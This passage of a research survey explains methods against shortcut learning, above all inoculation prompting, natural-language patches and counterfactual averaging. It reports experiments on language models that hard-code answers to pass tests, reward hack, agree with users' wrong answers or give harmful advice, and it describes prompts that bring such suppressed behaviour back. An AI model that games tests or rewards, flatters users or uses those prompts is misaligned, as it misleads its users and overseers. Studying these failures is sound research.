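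People can check a classifier's heat maps faster than they can draw maps themselves. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, showed online workers these heat maps and asked, "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" Two people judged each map. If both answered yes, training kept the classifier's attention where it was, and if both answered no, training penalized overlap with the old map. Maps with mixed answers had no effect on attention. A "no" rules out one region but doesn't identify where the bird is, so the classifier's attention could move to another part of the background.

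### Explanations that miss what the model uses

A network can satisfy the penalty and still rely on the shortcut. Suppose its output switches from one class to another when the brightness of a corner square crosses 0.5, and is constant otherwise. If the training squares have brightness 0.1 or 0.9, the gradient is zero at both values, so the penalty is also zero, even though changing 0.1 to 0.9 reverses the prediction. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary. *Right for Better Reasons* argues that these gradients, like many other explanations, only approximate the boundary. It instead constrains influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a prediction.

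Heat maps from a network's last layers also don't reliably show which part of the image the information came from. In a ResNet-50, each cell of the final 7 × 7 grid draws on most of the image, so a cell over the bird can still carry information about the water. This may be why penalizing input gradients worked better than penalizing the classifier's Grad-CAM map when Petryk and colleagues compared them using the same CLIP maps. Validation accuracy on waterbirds was 85.3% for gradients and 79.0% for Grad-CAM.

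Petryk and colleagues also measured how often the strongest point of a classifier's explanation fell on the bird. On the version of Waterbirds with no exceptions, GALS raised this rate from 46% to 59% and also improved accuracy. The attention branch network had a rate of only 26%, even though its worst-group accuracy was higher than with standard training. Weighting the classes also lowered the rate to 26% but barely changed worst-group accuracy. A map that highlights the bird is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has stopped using the background.

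## Requesting the shortcut in training prompts

Inoculation prompting changes only the prompts used to train an instruction-following language model, and leaves the flawed data, the loss and the model's internal vectors alone. The developer adds an instruction requesting the shortcut to every training prompt, trains on the original answers, and drops the instruction when the model is in use.

Suppose a model would learn from its training data to give restaurant reviews a high score whenever they mention ambiance. To prevent this, each training prompt includes the sentence "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The model can then fit the flawed scores by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to learn the association as a general rule. At test time, the prompt omits the sentence, and the model should judge the review on the rest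 of its content.

Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Nevan Wichers and colleagues ran the restaurant experiment. Daniel Tan and colleagues looked more closely at why the method works and when the unwanted behavior comes back.

### The restaurant experiment

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score reviews from CEBaB between 0 and 4. For training, they kept only reviews that fit the shortcut, so every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, such as "food, service", which made the shortcut easier to learn. The test reviews had the opposite pattern, so a model that based its score on whether a review mentioned ambiance would get most of them wrong.

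All six inoculation prompts beat ordinary training on the same data. The best one recovered most of the accuracy the model lost by training on data with the shortcut. The paper plots accuracies without giving exact numbers. Its chart comparing the six prompts with two unrelated instructions and no instruction runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Each result is an average over at least ten training runs.

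The unrelated instructions described reviews mentioning food or shoe size as having higher sentiment. They worked much less well than the instructions about ambiance, so the gain did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Instructing the model only at test time to use the full range of scores regardless of topic made little difference.

The topic lists may have made inoculation unusually easy, since the instruction could refer to them directly. But the method also did significantly better than the alternatives in a version without the lists, where the shortcut was any mention of food.

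### Choosing the wording

Prompts that described the shortcut as a fact worked better than prompts that told the model what to do, such as "Give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment than other reviews." Referring to ambiance as one of the listed topics also worked better than writing "reviews about ambiance". More detail did not always help, and a prompt that gave the exact scores for each kind of review did slightly worse.

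Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by how strongly it produces the unwanted behavior before any fine-tuning. For the restaurant task, they gave each instruction to the original model and measured

$$\text{elicitation} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same pattern}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{reversed pattern}}.$$

If an instruction gives 75% accuracy on reviews that follow the training pattern and 55% on reviews with the pattern reversed, its score is the difference, 20 points. Across the nine training conditions, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after inoculation.

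That correlation is strong, but three of the nine conditions used unrelated instructions or none, and these should do badly on both measures. The correlation is better evidence for rejecting irrelevant prompts than for ranking good ones. It was weaker in the other settings, at 0.57 for coding with the model Mixtral, 0.57 for agreeing with users and 0.69 for toxic replies. A developer also needs some reviews with the reversed pattern to calculate the score.

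A model may refuse to follow the instruction. In tests with harmful advice, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the behavior, perhaps because models rejected harmful requests. The best of ten rephrasings was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

### Coding and agreement with users

In the coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B on solutions that passed the test shown in the prompt but didn't solve the problem. For example, one function was supposed to find a number's smallest prime divisor. The test checked that it returned 2 for the input 10, so the training solution returned 2 for every input. The inoculation prompts asked for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs.

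Even when every training solution was of this kind, inoculated models wrote more correct solutions and hard-coded fewer answers than models trained without the instruction. Models trained with two of the four inoculation prompts also wrote more correct solutions than the original model. Wichers and colleagues think the flawed examples still taught the models to follow instructions and write valid code. Models trained with four unrelated instructions, such as one against writing C#, did much worse.

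Wording mattered more in the experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the training data for Gemma 2B, users proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and were always correct. The model learned to praise them and confirm their answers, and afterward it often confirmed wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct." to the training prompts reduced this considerably. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit, and some prompts that elicited similar amounts of sycophancy from the original model had very different effects when used in training.

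Training prompts that told the model to praise the user made it praise users less, but mostly failed to reduce its agreement with wrong answers. An instruction can therefore suppress the behavior it names without suppressing a closely related one. For a developer, "the model flatters users" and "the model accepts users' mistakes" are different failure descriptions, even if both behaviors appear in the same training answers.

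Tan and colleagues showed the same selectivity by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. After training with an instruction to capitalize, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

### Why it may work

The proposed explanation is that training changes a model less when the prompt already makes the answer likely. In a summary of the work by Wichers and colleagues, Anthropic says that a model that already cheats on tests when asked does not need to learn to cheat during training.

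Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express this mathematically. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the original model's probability of answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x, s)$ its probability when the prompt also contains the instruction $s$. The instruction's effect is

$$A(x,y) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x, s) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

If the flawed data gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y \mid x)$, ordinary training acts as if it rewarded the model by

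$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Adding the instruction replaces the denominator with $\pi_0(y \mid x, s)$, which gives

$$r_{\text{inoculated}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta A(x,y).$$

Both rewards leave out a term that is the same for every answer. The more the instruction raises the probability of the flawed answer, the less reward remains for learning it.

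Suppose the original model gives a review that mentions ambiance a high score 20% of the time, and such reviews have high scores 80% of the time in the flawed data. Ordinary training has to change the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. If the instruction alone raises the odds to 2:1, training only has to double them. If that doubling carries over to prompts without the instruction, the odds there become 1:2, and the model gives a high score 33% of the time instead of 80%.

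The derivation doesn't prove that the change carries over in this way. It also covers only the final distribution, not how gradient training reaches it. Bhalla and colleagues did find that inoculation reduced traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in Llama 3.1 8B after they added these traits to 5% of its training data. The reduction varied by trait.

Tan and colleagues tested the explanation with a prompt that initially had nothing to do with the behavior. They taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when the prompt was "You are Alice." and Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on German answers. When this second round used an ordinary prompt, the model started speaking German even as Bob, but when it used "You are Alice.", the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt had become an inoculation prompt because the model had already learned to answer it in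 German. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment in which Alice wrote in capitals.

The coding results fit the explanation less well, because several prompts worked well in training even though none made the original Qwen 2 cheat in tests. These prompts may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to appear in the samples. In that case, measuring elicitation would not have identified them.

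### When the behavior returns

Inoculation ties the unwanted behavior to certain prompts without removing it from the model. When Wichers and colleagues gave the inoculated restaurant model the ambiance instruction again at test time, it was less accurate than a model trained without inoculation. Training had made it better at using the shortcut on request. After inoculation, Qwen 2.5 7B also cheated more when asked to and complied more often with other harmful requests. The other four models they tested showed no increase in following requests for the unwanted behavior.

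Prompts that resemble the training instruction can also bring the behavior back. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers, which earlier work had prevented by presenting the code as teaching material. Tan and colleagues regard this presentation as a form of inoculation. When they put "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" in the system prompt of a model trained this way, it again gave harmful answers to a small fraction of unrelated questions, which a test with only the default prompt would have missed. The original model gave none with the same prompt.

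The desired behavior can also become tied to the training prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke use the term "conditionalization" for a model showing what it learned only when the prompt has features that were present in training. Since inoculation changes the training prompt but not the test prompt, part of its apparent effect may come from this mismatch. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt brought the desired behavior back at test time but also increased the unwanted behavior.

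Their objection does not account for the whole effect, because the instructions about shoe size and C# also created a mismatch but worked less well than the relevant ones. The objection still means that developers should check whether inoculation has also suppressed the skill the data was meant to teach. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalized English 35% of the time with a standard system prompt, and 75% of the time when the prompt also contained "Be concise."

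### Leaving some examples uninoculated

If every training prompt requests the unwanted behavior, the model never sees an example of what to do without the request. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add such examples with a method called stratified inoculation. They pair a small set of clean examples, which show the desired behavior without the unwanted one, with varied prompts. Some of these prompts are neutral or unrelated, and others explicitly forbid the unwanted behavior. The remaining examples get the inoculation prompt, which requests it.

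In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the method repeated them until they made up 25% of training. Across six combinations of model and behavior, including writing in capital letters and giving dangerous medical advice, models trained this way showed the unwanted behavior less often under ordinary prompts than models trained with standard inoculation. They also kept more of the desired behavior on average. Repeating the clean examples while still inoculating all of them helped less, so the varied prompts contributed to the gain.

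A developer has to identify the clean examples, and mistaking a flawed example for a clean one is much worse than the reverse. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put flawed examples in the clean set, the unwanted behavior became considerably more common. Inoculating clean examples by mistake had little effect. It is therefore safer to include only examples that are almost certainly clean, even if few remain. The original restaurant data contained no clean examples, because every review fit the shortcut, so a developer would first have to find or write some.

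### Instructions that users can't type

Users can still bring the behavior back by typing the inoculation prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaces the English instruction with a new token added to the model's vocabulary. The token's vectors are trained on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted behavior, while the model's other parameters stay fixed. The token then serves as the whole inoculation prompt in training that also includes clean examples, like those in stratified inoculation. The developer deletes the token before releasing the model, so users can't type anything that produces the token.

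They repeated the coding task on newer models. The table shows how often each model hard-coded answers to new problems, both when the prompt didn't ask for it and when a user typed the English instruction or a close variant.

| Training | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation, not asked | 96.3% | 98.5% | 87.1% |
| Stratified inoculation, not asked | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
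| New token, not asked | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Original model, asked | 31.5% | 96.9% | 40.1% |
| Stratified inoculation, asked | 75.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| New token, asked | 29.7% | 73.7% | 10.4% |

Both methods almost eliminated hard-coding when the prompt didn't request it, although the clean examples probably caused part of the drop from the first row. After stratified inoculation, adding the instruction to the prompt brought back most of the hard-coding. The new token prevented this on Qwen and OLMo, while Gemma had already hard-coded nearly every answer on request before any fine-tuning. Other descriptions of hard-coding still triggered it on Qwen and Gemma.

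The new token did not help with sycophancy. With it, Qwen confirmed 27.4% of users' wrong answers without being asked to, compared with 29.8% after ordinary training and 17.7% after stratified inoculation. OLMo also lost part of the desired behavior on several other tasks. The unwanted behavior is still in the model, since it returned when Africa and Holmes put the deleted token back.

### Use in training Claude

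Companies already use inoculation prompting in training. Citing Anthropic's risk reports, Africa and Holmes write that the company used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure against harmful generalization in Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite earlier work at Anthropic that applied it during reinforcement learning to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how training scores its answers.

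Wichers, Tan and their colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers, so an instruction to cheat can also change which answers it learns from. Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in that setting.

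## Natural-language patches applied at inference time

A natural-language patch can correct a model that is already in use, whereas inoculation prompting works only during training. A patch is a rule of the form "if condition, then consequence", which the developer can add, rewrite or delete at any time. Murty and colleagues' system needs one extra round of training before it can use patches, but adding a patch after that requires no retraining.

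### Checking the condition and applying the consequence

The system adds two components to the original classifier $f$. The gating head estimates the probability $g(x,c)$ that condition $c$ holds for input $x$. The interpreter head predicts the label from the input and the consequence $q$, which gives $I(x,q)$. The output combines the new prediction with the old one:

$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\, I(x,q) + [1 - g(x,c)]\, f(x).$$

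Suppose the original classifier gives "The tacos were the bomb" only a 0.2 probability of being positive, and the patch is "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". With a gate value of $g = 0.9$ and $I = 0.95$, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875, so the review counts as positive. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", the gate value should be close to zero. At $g = 0.05$, with the other values unchanged, the probability would rise only from 0.2 to 0.24.

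This patch supplies a fact, and the interpreter predicts the label. If the same review criticizes the service at length, the interpreter can still predict a negative label. An override patch, such as "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative", sets the label directly, so it needs no interpreter.

### Training with invented words

Murty and colleagues first fine-tuned the language model T5-large on the ordinary task. They then wrote templates for patches and matching inputs, and trained the two heads on the resulting synthetic examples. The gating head learned to give a high score to a condition that holds and low scores to randomly chosen conditions that don't.

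If the templates contained only real words, the model could learn from the labels that "yummy" is positive and "greasy" is negative, and ignore the patch. Many examples therefore use invented words, as in "The food at the restaurant was wug". The patch defines "wug" as good in one example and as bad in another, so the model can't learn a fixed meaning for it.

A model trained with invented words can still copy the patch, for instance by predicting a positive label whenever the consequence is "food is good". Murty and colleagues therefore also made the label independent of the consequence. If the patch defines "wug" as good, "The food was not wug" is still negative, so the model has to use both the patch and the review. In tests where the patch supplied a necessary fact, accuracy was 70.6% with invented words in training and 55.6% without them.

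### Controlled tests and real reviews

The first tests used short sentences about restaurants. Some patches had abstract conditions, such as food being described as weird. The system had to apply that patch to "The pizza at the restaurant was weird" but not to "The waiter was weird". The table compares the system with regular expressions, which search for fixed text patterns, and with putting the patch in front of the input as a prompt.

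| Method | Override patch applies: accuracy | Override patch doesn't apply: predictions unchanged | Fact needed: accuracy | Fact not needed: predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | | 59.1% | |
| Regular expressions | 50.0% | 100% | 59.9% | 100% |
| Patch in the prompt | 68.7% | 63.8% | 64.3% | 85.4% |
| Gating and interpretation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores are for simple sentences similar to the training templates. On a harder task, judging whether two people in a text are married, patches raised accuracy from 14.5% to 47.2%. About two-thirds of that gain came from the synthetic training data, since the model reached 35.8% after patch training with no patches applied. Regular expressions reached 45.8%.

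For the tests on real data, Murty and colleagues wrote patches after looking at 10 to 20 errors. The table gives accuracy, except for the last row, which gives F1 scores.

| Data | Original model | After patch training, no patches | Regular expressions | Patches in the prompt | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews mentioning stars | 93.1 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Reviews with slang such as "bomb" | 89.1 | 88.6 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
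| The same words in their usual sense | 100 | 100 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 100 |
| Clothing reviews | 89.6 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Married couples (F1) | 65.5 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

The gains on reviews were small, and on clothing reviews the patches barely beat regular expressions. Their advantage is clearer where context matters. For example, a regular expression for one-star reviews also matches "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent". In restaurant reviews that praised either the food or the service but not both, patches about one of them raised agreement with the patch from 52.1% to 79.6%. The patches changed only 0.6% of predictions where they didn't apply.

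Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labeled examples to match the patches on the star reviews and the married couples, but only 16 on the slang reviews. Labeling those 16 would have taken about as much work as writing the patches, which required inspecting 10 to 20 errors. But fine-tuning on more slang examples made the model worse at recognizing the same words in their usual sense.

### Patches that hurt alone but help together

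The system for identifying married couples used seven override patches, such as "If $p_1$ and $p_2$ have a son, then label is positive". Used alone, six of them gave a lower F1 than the original model, and one of those six scored 49.4. The seventh reached 66.8 alone, and all seven together reached 72.9.

Murty and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated gates. Suppose the text says that Ann and Tom have a son, and the original model gives a 0.7 probability that they are married. A patch for "$p_1$ is the daughter of $p_2$", whose label is negative, wrongly gets a gate of 0.6. Used alone, this patch lowers the probability to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. With the whole library available, the system applies only the patch with the highest gate. If the patch about having a son gets a gate of 0.9, the probability becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97.

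The comparison between gates didn't always pick a patch that applied. When patching changed the prediction, the chosen patch's condition held in only 42.9% of cases. Among changes that produced the correct label, it held in 72.3%, so more than a quarter of the corrections came from a patch that should not have applied. Deleting one patch can therefore let a worse one take its place, so a developer needs to test the whole library after every change.

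### Limits of the patch system

The system can't combine patches. In an example from Murty and colleagues, one patch is that caviar is a kind of food, and another is that caviar described as overpowering is spoiled. A review might require both patches, but the system would use only one.

The gating head also has to check every patch for every input, so doubling the number of patches about doubles the checking time. A quick similarity search could first select a few candidates, at the risk of missing the right one. The templates also determine the types of patch in advance, and Murty and colleagues expect poor results on new types, such as patches that require counting.

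A patch changes the output but leaves the learned shortcut in place. Suppose a model treats any mention of ambiance as a sign of a positive review. The patch "If food is bad, then label is negative" would correct its prediction for a review that mentions candlelight and tough lamb. If the review mentioned candlelight, good lamb and a rude waiter, the patch wouldn't apply, and the model would still rely on the candlelight. A description such as "relies on ambiance" can't serve as an override patch because a mention of ambiance doesn't determine the correct label. The developer has to write rules based on what should determine the label.

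### Conditional corrections in prompts

Today, a developer would probably write the same correction into a language model's prompt. This worked badly in the 2022 tests reported in the tables, though the T5 model used there had been fine-tuned for one task rather than to follow instructions. Murty and colleagues also tried GPT-3 informally and saw the same problem.

Current models can follow simple conditional rules. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) gave three open models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", along with eight examples. Accuracy was between 93% and 100% across six languages.

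The models also appear to have an internal counterpart to the gate. Thavarasa and Sukumar copied a vector from the middle layers of a run where the condition was false into a run where it was true, and the answer changed almost every time. Copying the vector from a run where the condition was still true but the two answers were swapped had almost no effect. They found no similarly general mechanism for choosing the answer. A direction that switched between "dog" and "cat" did not work for other pairs of words.

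Long prompts with many rules are harder for models to follow. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng et al., 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on instructions from 50 real applications, averaging 1,723 words. Each model met between 24% and 42% of the conditional requirements and between 46% and 60% of the plain ones. When the researchers removed the conditions from failed requirements, the models met more than 30% of them, which suggests that they had misjudged the condition in those cases. The benchmark scores only requirements whose condition is met, so it doesn't measure how often models apply a rule when its condition isn't met.

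Rules can also interfere with each other. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models asked whether a text breaks a rule find fewer violations when the prompt contains the full set of 57 rules than when it contains only that rule. Murty and colleagues' gating head avoids this by checking each condition separately, so the computation it needs grows with the size of the library.

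### Corrections applied where they don't belong

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error for 100 pieces of feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They put each one in Mistral 7B's prompt with an instruction to apply it only where relevant. The first column below shows how much better the answers followed the feedback than before, with a maximum of 1. The second shows how much answers changed on requests the feedback didn't cover, where 0 is ideal.

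| Method | Feedback applies | Feedback doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on generated examples | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Having the model reason first made it misapply feedback less, but also made it follow relevant feedback less. The training method balanced the two better. GPT-4 writes requests that the feedback covers and similar ones that it doesn't, such as a question about C++ libraries when the feedback concerns Python code. The model then learns to follow the feedback on the requests it covers and keep its original answers on the others. Unlike a patch, this method requires training for each new piece of feedback.

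Later systems still apply stored information where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants bring up stored facts about a user when they are irrelevant or unhelpful. Adding a memory system lowered scores by 26% to 61%. In content moderation, *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a model that correctly treated a post about crying at a desk as ordinary sadness, but classified it as a mental-health risk after the system retrieved rules from similar cases. One remedy is to narrow the rule, as in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), where a language model adds exceptions to a rule that covers too much.

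A model may use information even when it recognizes that the information doesn't apply. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, gave six open models true facts about the wrong year, place or entity, such as a state's minimum wage for 2016 when the question was about 2015. On questions the models had answered correctly on their own, these facts led them to the wrong answer 29% of the time. When asked separately, the models recognized 62% of such facts as not applicable, but even then they gave the misleading answer on 20% of the questions.

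Instructing the models to use only applicable information, and otherwise abstain, cut these errors from 29% to 15%. Correct answers also fell, from 57% to 7%, because the models abstained on 78% of the questions. The instruction called for abstaining in those cases, but it also lowered accuracy from 99% to 91% when the only fact provided was the right one.

Results are better for familiar professional rules. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on cases such as when a doctor may withhold information. The models' recommended actions scored an average of 95.9% for agreement with the rules. Only about a quarter of the scenarios tested exceptions, though, so this figure mostly reflects the default rules. The rules also came from professional codes, not from the prompt, so the test provides little evidence about whether models would apply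 a developer's new rule as accurately.

### Instructions to ignore a cue

The simplest correction for a shortcut is to tell the model to ignore it. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested this on models that had learned a shortcut in fine-tuning, where every question had the annotation "(Reward: 5)" next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. When they moved the high reward to a wrong option and told the models to ignore the annotation, Qwen3-8B still chose that option on 97% of questions and Gemma-2-9B on all of them. Models fine-tuned without annotations answered 78% and 86% correctly under the same instruction.

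The test used only one wording of the instruction and one training run per model, but the failure was almost complete. Including the instruction during training didn't help either, because the annotation still marked the correct answer in every training example. For models that take images, *SpurLens* (2025) similarly finds that naming the shortcut in the prompt doesn't remove reliance on it.

Training a model to resist a misleading cue may also make it ignore useful information. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two models to give the same answer with and without hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four training methods they tried made the models follow wrong hints less, but also reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much. The training also worked less well when the hint came after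 the answer options instead of before the question, where it had been during training.

Jia and Wu's models responded much better to a competing label than to the instruction. When the correct option was tagged "(Correct answer)" and a wrong one had the high reward, Qwen3 followed the reward on only 14% of questions. Like an override patch, the tag supplies the answer, so it can be used only if someone already knows the answer. Deleting the annotations doesn't require that knowledge, and without them the fine-tuned models answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly on average.

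## Averaging predictions over counterfactual edits at inference time

A shortcut is easy to delete from the input when it is a separate annotation, such as a reward next to an answer option, but a person's gender is harder to delete because names, pronouns and titles reveal it throughout a biography. Matton and colleagues keep the shortcut in the text and create a version of the input for each of its possible values. When the task is to predict a person's occupation, an editing model writes one version of the biography about a woman and one about a man. The original model makes a prediction for each version, and a program averages the two predictions.

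This is counterfactual test-time augmentation. Unlike training on such edits, it needs no labeled examples.

### How the shortcut shifts a prediction

Suppose a model has to distinguish paralegals from attorneys, and in its training data 95% of the paralegals are women and 95% of the attorneys are men. Let $f^*(x)$ be the ideal probability that biography $x$ describes a paralegal, judged only by the work it describes. Let $x_s$ be the version of the biography with gender $s$. The prediction of the model $M$ is then

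$$\text{logit}\, M(x_s) = \text{logit}\, f^*(x) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{paralegal})}{P(s \mid \text{attorney})},$$

where $\text{logit}\, p = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. The shortcut adds a constant that depends on the gender but not on the rest of the biography.

If the ideal probability is 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Making the subject a woman multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which gives a probability of 0.97. Making the subject a man divides the odds by 19, which gives a probability of 0.07. The plain average of the two probabilities is 0.52.

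The equation assumes that the model's probabilities match its training data and that the edits change nothing but gender. It also assumes that, within each occupation, gender is unrelated to the work described. If most female attorneys in the data practiced family law, for example, changing the gender would shift some biographies more than others. For the average to stay reliable after deployment, only the relationship between gender and occupation may differ from the training data.

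### Ranking and confidence

The plain average keeps the ideal ranking, because both predictions rise with the ideal probability, but it distorts confidence. A biography with an ideal probability of 0.9 gets predictions of 0.99 and 0.32, which average 0.66. It still ranks above the one at 0.52, so the average would work for finding the most likely paralegals, but it would work badly for a rule that acts only on probabilities above 0.8.

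With more than two shortcut values, the average can also fall on the wrong side of 0.5. In a second task, Matton and colleagues had models grade solutions to math problems, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion. In the training data, "I think this solution is correct" followed 47.5% of the correct solutions and 2.5% of the incorrect ones, and so did the more neutral-sounding "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct". Two of the three possible opinions therefore push the prediction toward "correct". According to the equation, a solution with an ideal probability of 0.3 would get predictions of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.02. Their average is 0.60, so the model would accept a solution that is probably wrong.

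### Weights from the model's own probabilities

Unequal weights can restore the ideal probability. The right weight for each gender is its share among training biographies that describe the same work. For the biography with an ideal probability of 0.6, the weight for "woman" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and the weight for "man" is 0.41. The weighted average is 0.59 × 0.97 + 0.41 × 0.07, or 0.60.

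Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, had proved a similar result for predictors that must treat people the same whatever their demographic group. The most accurate such predictor averages the prediction for the actual person with the prediction for the same person in the other group. The weights are the two groups' shares of the population, so they are the same for everyone. In the occupation example, the weights have to vary with the work described, because it makes one gender more likely than the other.

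A user of a finished model seldom has its training data. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability $L(x_s)$ that the model assigns to the text of each version:

$$w_s(x) = \frac{L(x_s)}{\sum_{s'} L(x_{s'})}.$$

A model trained on the skewed biographies should assign a higher probability to a paralegal's duties in a text about a woman. But $L$ is a product over all the words, so it also reflects how natural each edit sounds. If one version contains a single awkward word 20 times less probable than its counterpart, weights that should be 50% and 50% become 95% and 5%.

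### Deciding when to trust the weights

Three tests, none of which needs labels, determine whether to use these weights or the plain average. The first measures the strength of the shortcut. For $N$ test inputs and two shortcut values $s$ and $s'$, the average logit shift is

$$\Delta_{s,s'} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \text{logit}\, M(x_{i,s}) - \text{logit}\, M(x_{i,s'}) \right].$$

The ideal log-odds cancel, which leaves $\lambda(s) - \lambda(s')$. In the paralegal example, this is 2.94 − (−2.94) ≈ 5.89, computed from unrounded values. If the largest shift between any two values is below 0.5, the method uses the plain average, which can't be far from the ideal. A shift of 0.5 would move a probability from 50% to about 62%. The logit shift can also be used to check other corrections, but it can miss a shortcut that raises predictions on some inputs and lowers them on others, because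 those shifts cancel in the average.

The second test checks whether the weights favor the same shortcut value on nearly every input, and fails if the median weight on one value exceeds 0.8. The third checks whether the weights follow the content. The weight on "woman" should rise as the described work becomes more typical of a paralegal, and the test requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5. If any test fails, the method uses the plain average. Matton and colleagues fixed all three thresholds before running the tests.

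### Results with the shortcut reversed

They fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on either the whole text or only the label. The training data had a 95% shortcut, which they reversed in the test data. Most of the paralegals in the test data were men, and most of the correct math solutions came with the opinion that they were incorrect. The table shows AUROC, which here measures how well a model ranks paralegals above attorneys, or correct solutions above incorrect ones.

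| Prediction | Math, whole text | Occupation, whole text | Math, label only | Occupation, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Shortcut removed | 0.659 | 0.919 | 0.662 | 0.942 |
| Plain average | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Likelihood weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Weights chosen by the tests | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Model trained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

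On occupation, the corrected models did almost as well as models trained on balanced data. The likelihood weights worked when the model had been fine-tuned on the whole text. They also improved calibration, with an average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies of 0.051, compared with 0.176 for the plain average. Fine-tuning on labels only did not train the model's text probabilities to match the training data, and the weights then made results worse. In those cases, the plain average was selected every time based on the tests.

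The math results are less convincing. The corrected models ranked solutions better than the balanced models when both had trained on the whole text, perhaps because the likelihood weights act as a second prediction of the label. But balanced training on labels alone gave the best AUROC, 0.791. Those models graded 71.5% of solutions correctly, while the plain average reached 52.1% after the same kind of training, which is close to guessing, probably in part because of the two opinions that push toward "correct".

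The log-odds equation also held only approximately. If it were exact, removing the opinion would give the same AUROC as averaging over all three opinions, but with whole-text training, removal gave 0.659 and averaging gave 0.700. Every solution in the fine-tuning data came with an opinion, so a text without one was unlike anything the models had been fine-tuned on.

Correcting for a shortcut makes predictions worse when the shortcut still holds. On test data with the same pattern as the training data, the original occupation predictions had an AUROC of 0.988 after whole-text training, compared with 0.921 for the corrected ones. The correction is therefore worth using only if a developer expects the relationship to change or has another reason to exclude the feature, such as fairness.

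The six models also followed the user's opinion without any fine-tuning. On the reversed math data their AUROC was 0.113, and the plain average raised it to 0.609. On occupation it rose only from 0.762 to 0.792.

### Removing the cue or replacing it at random

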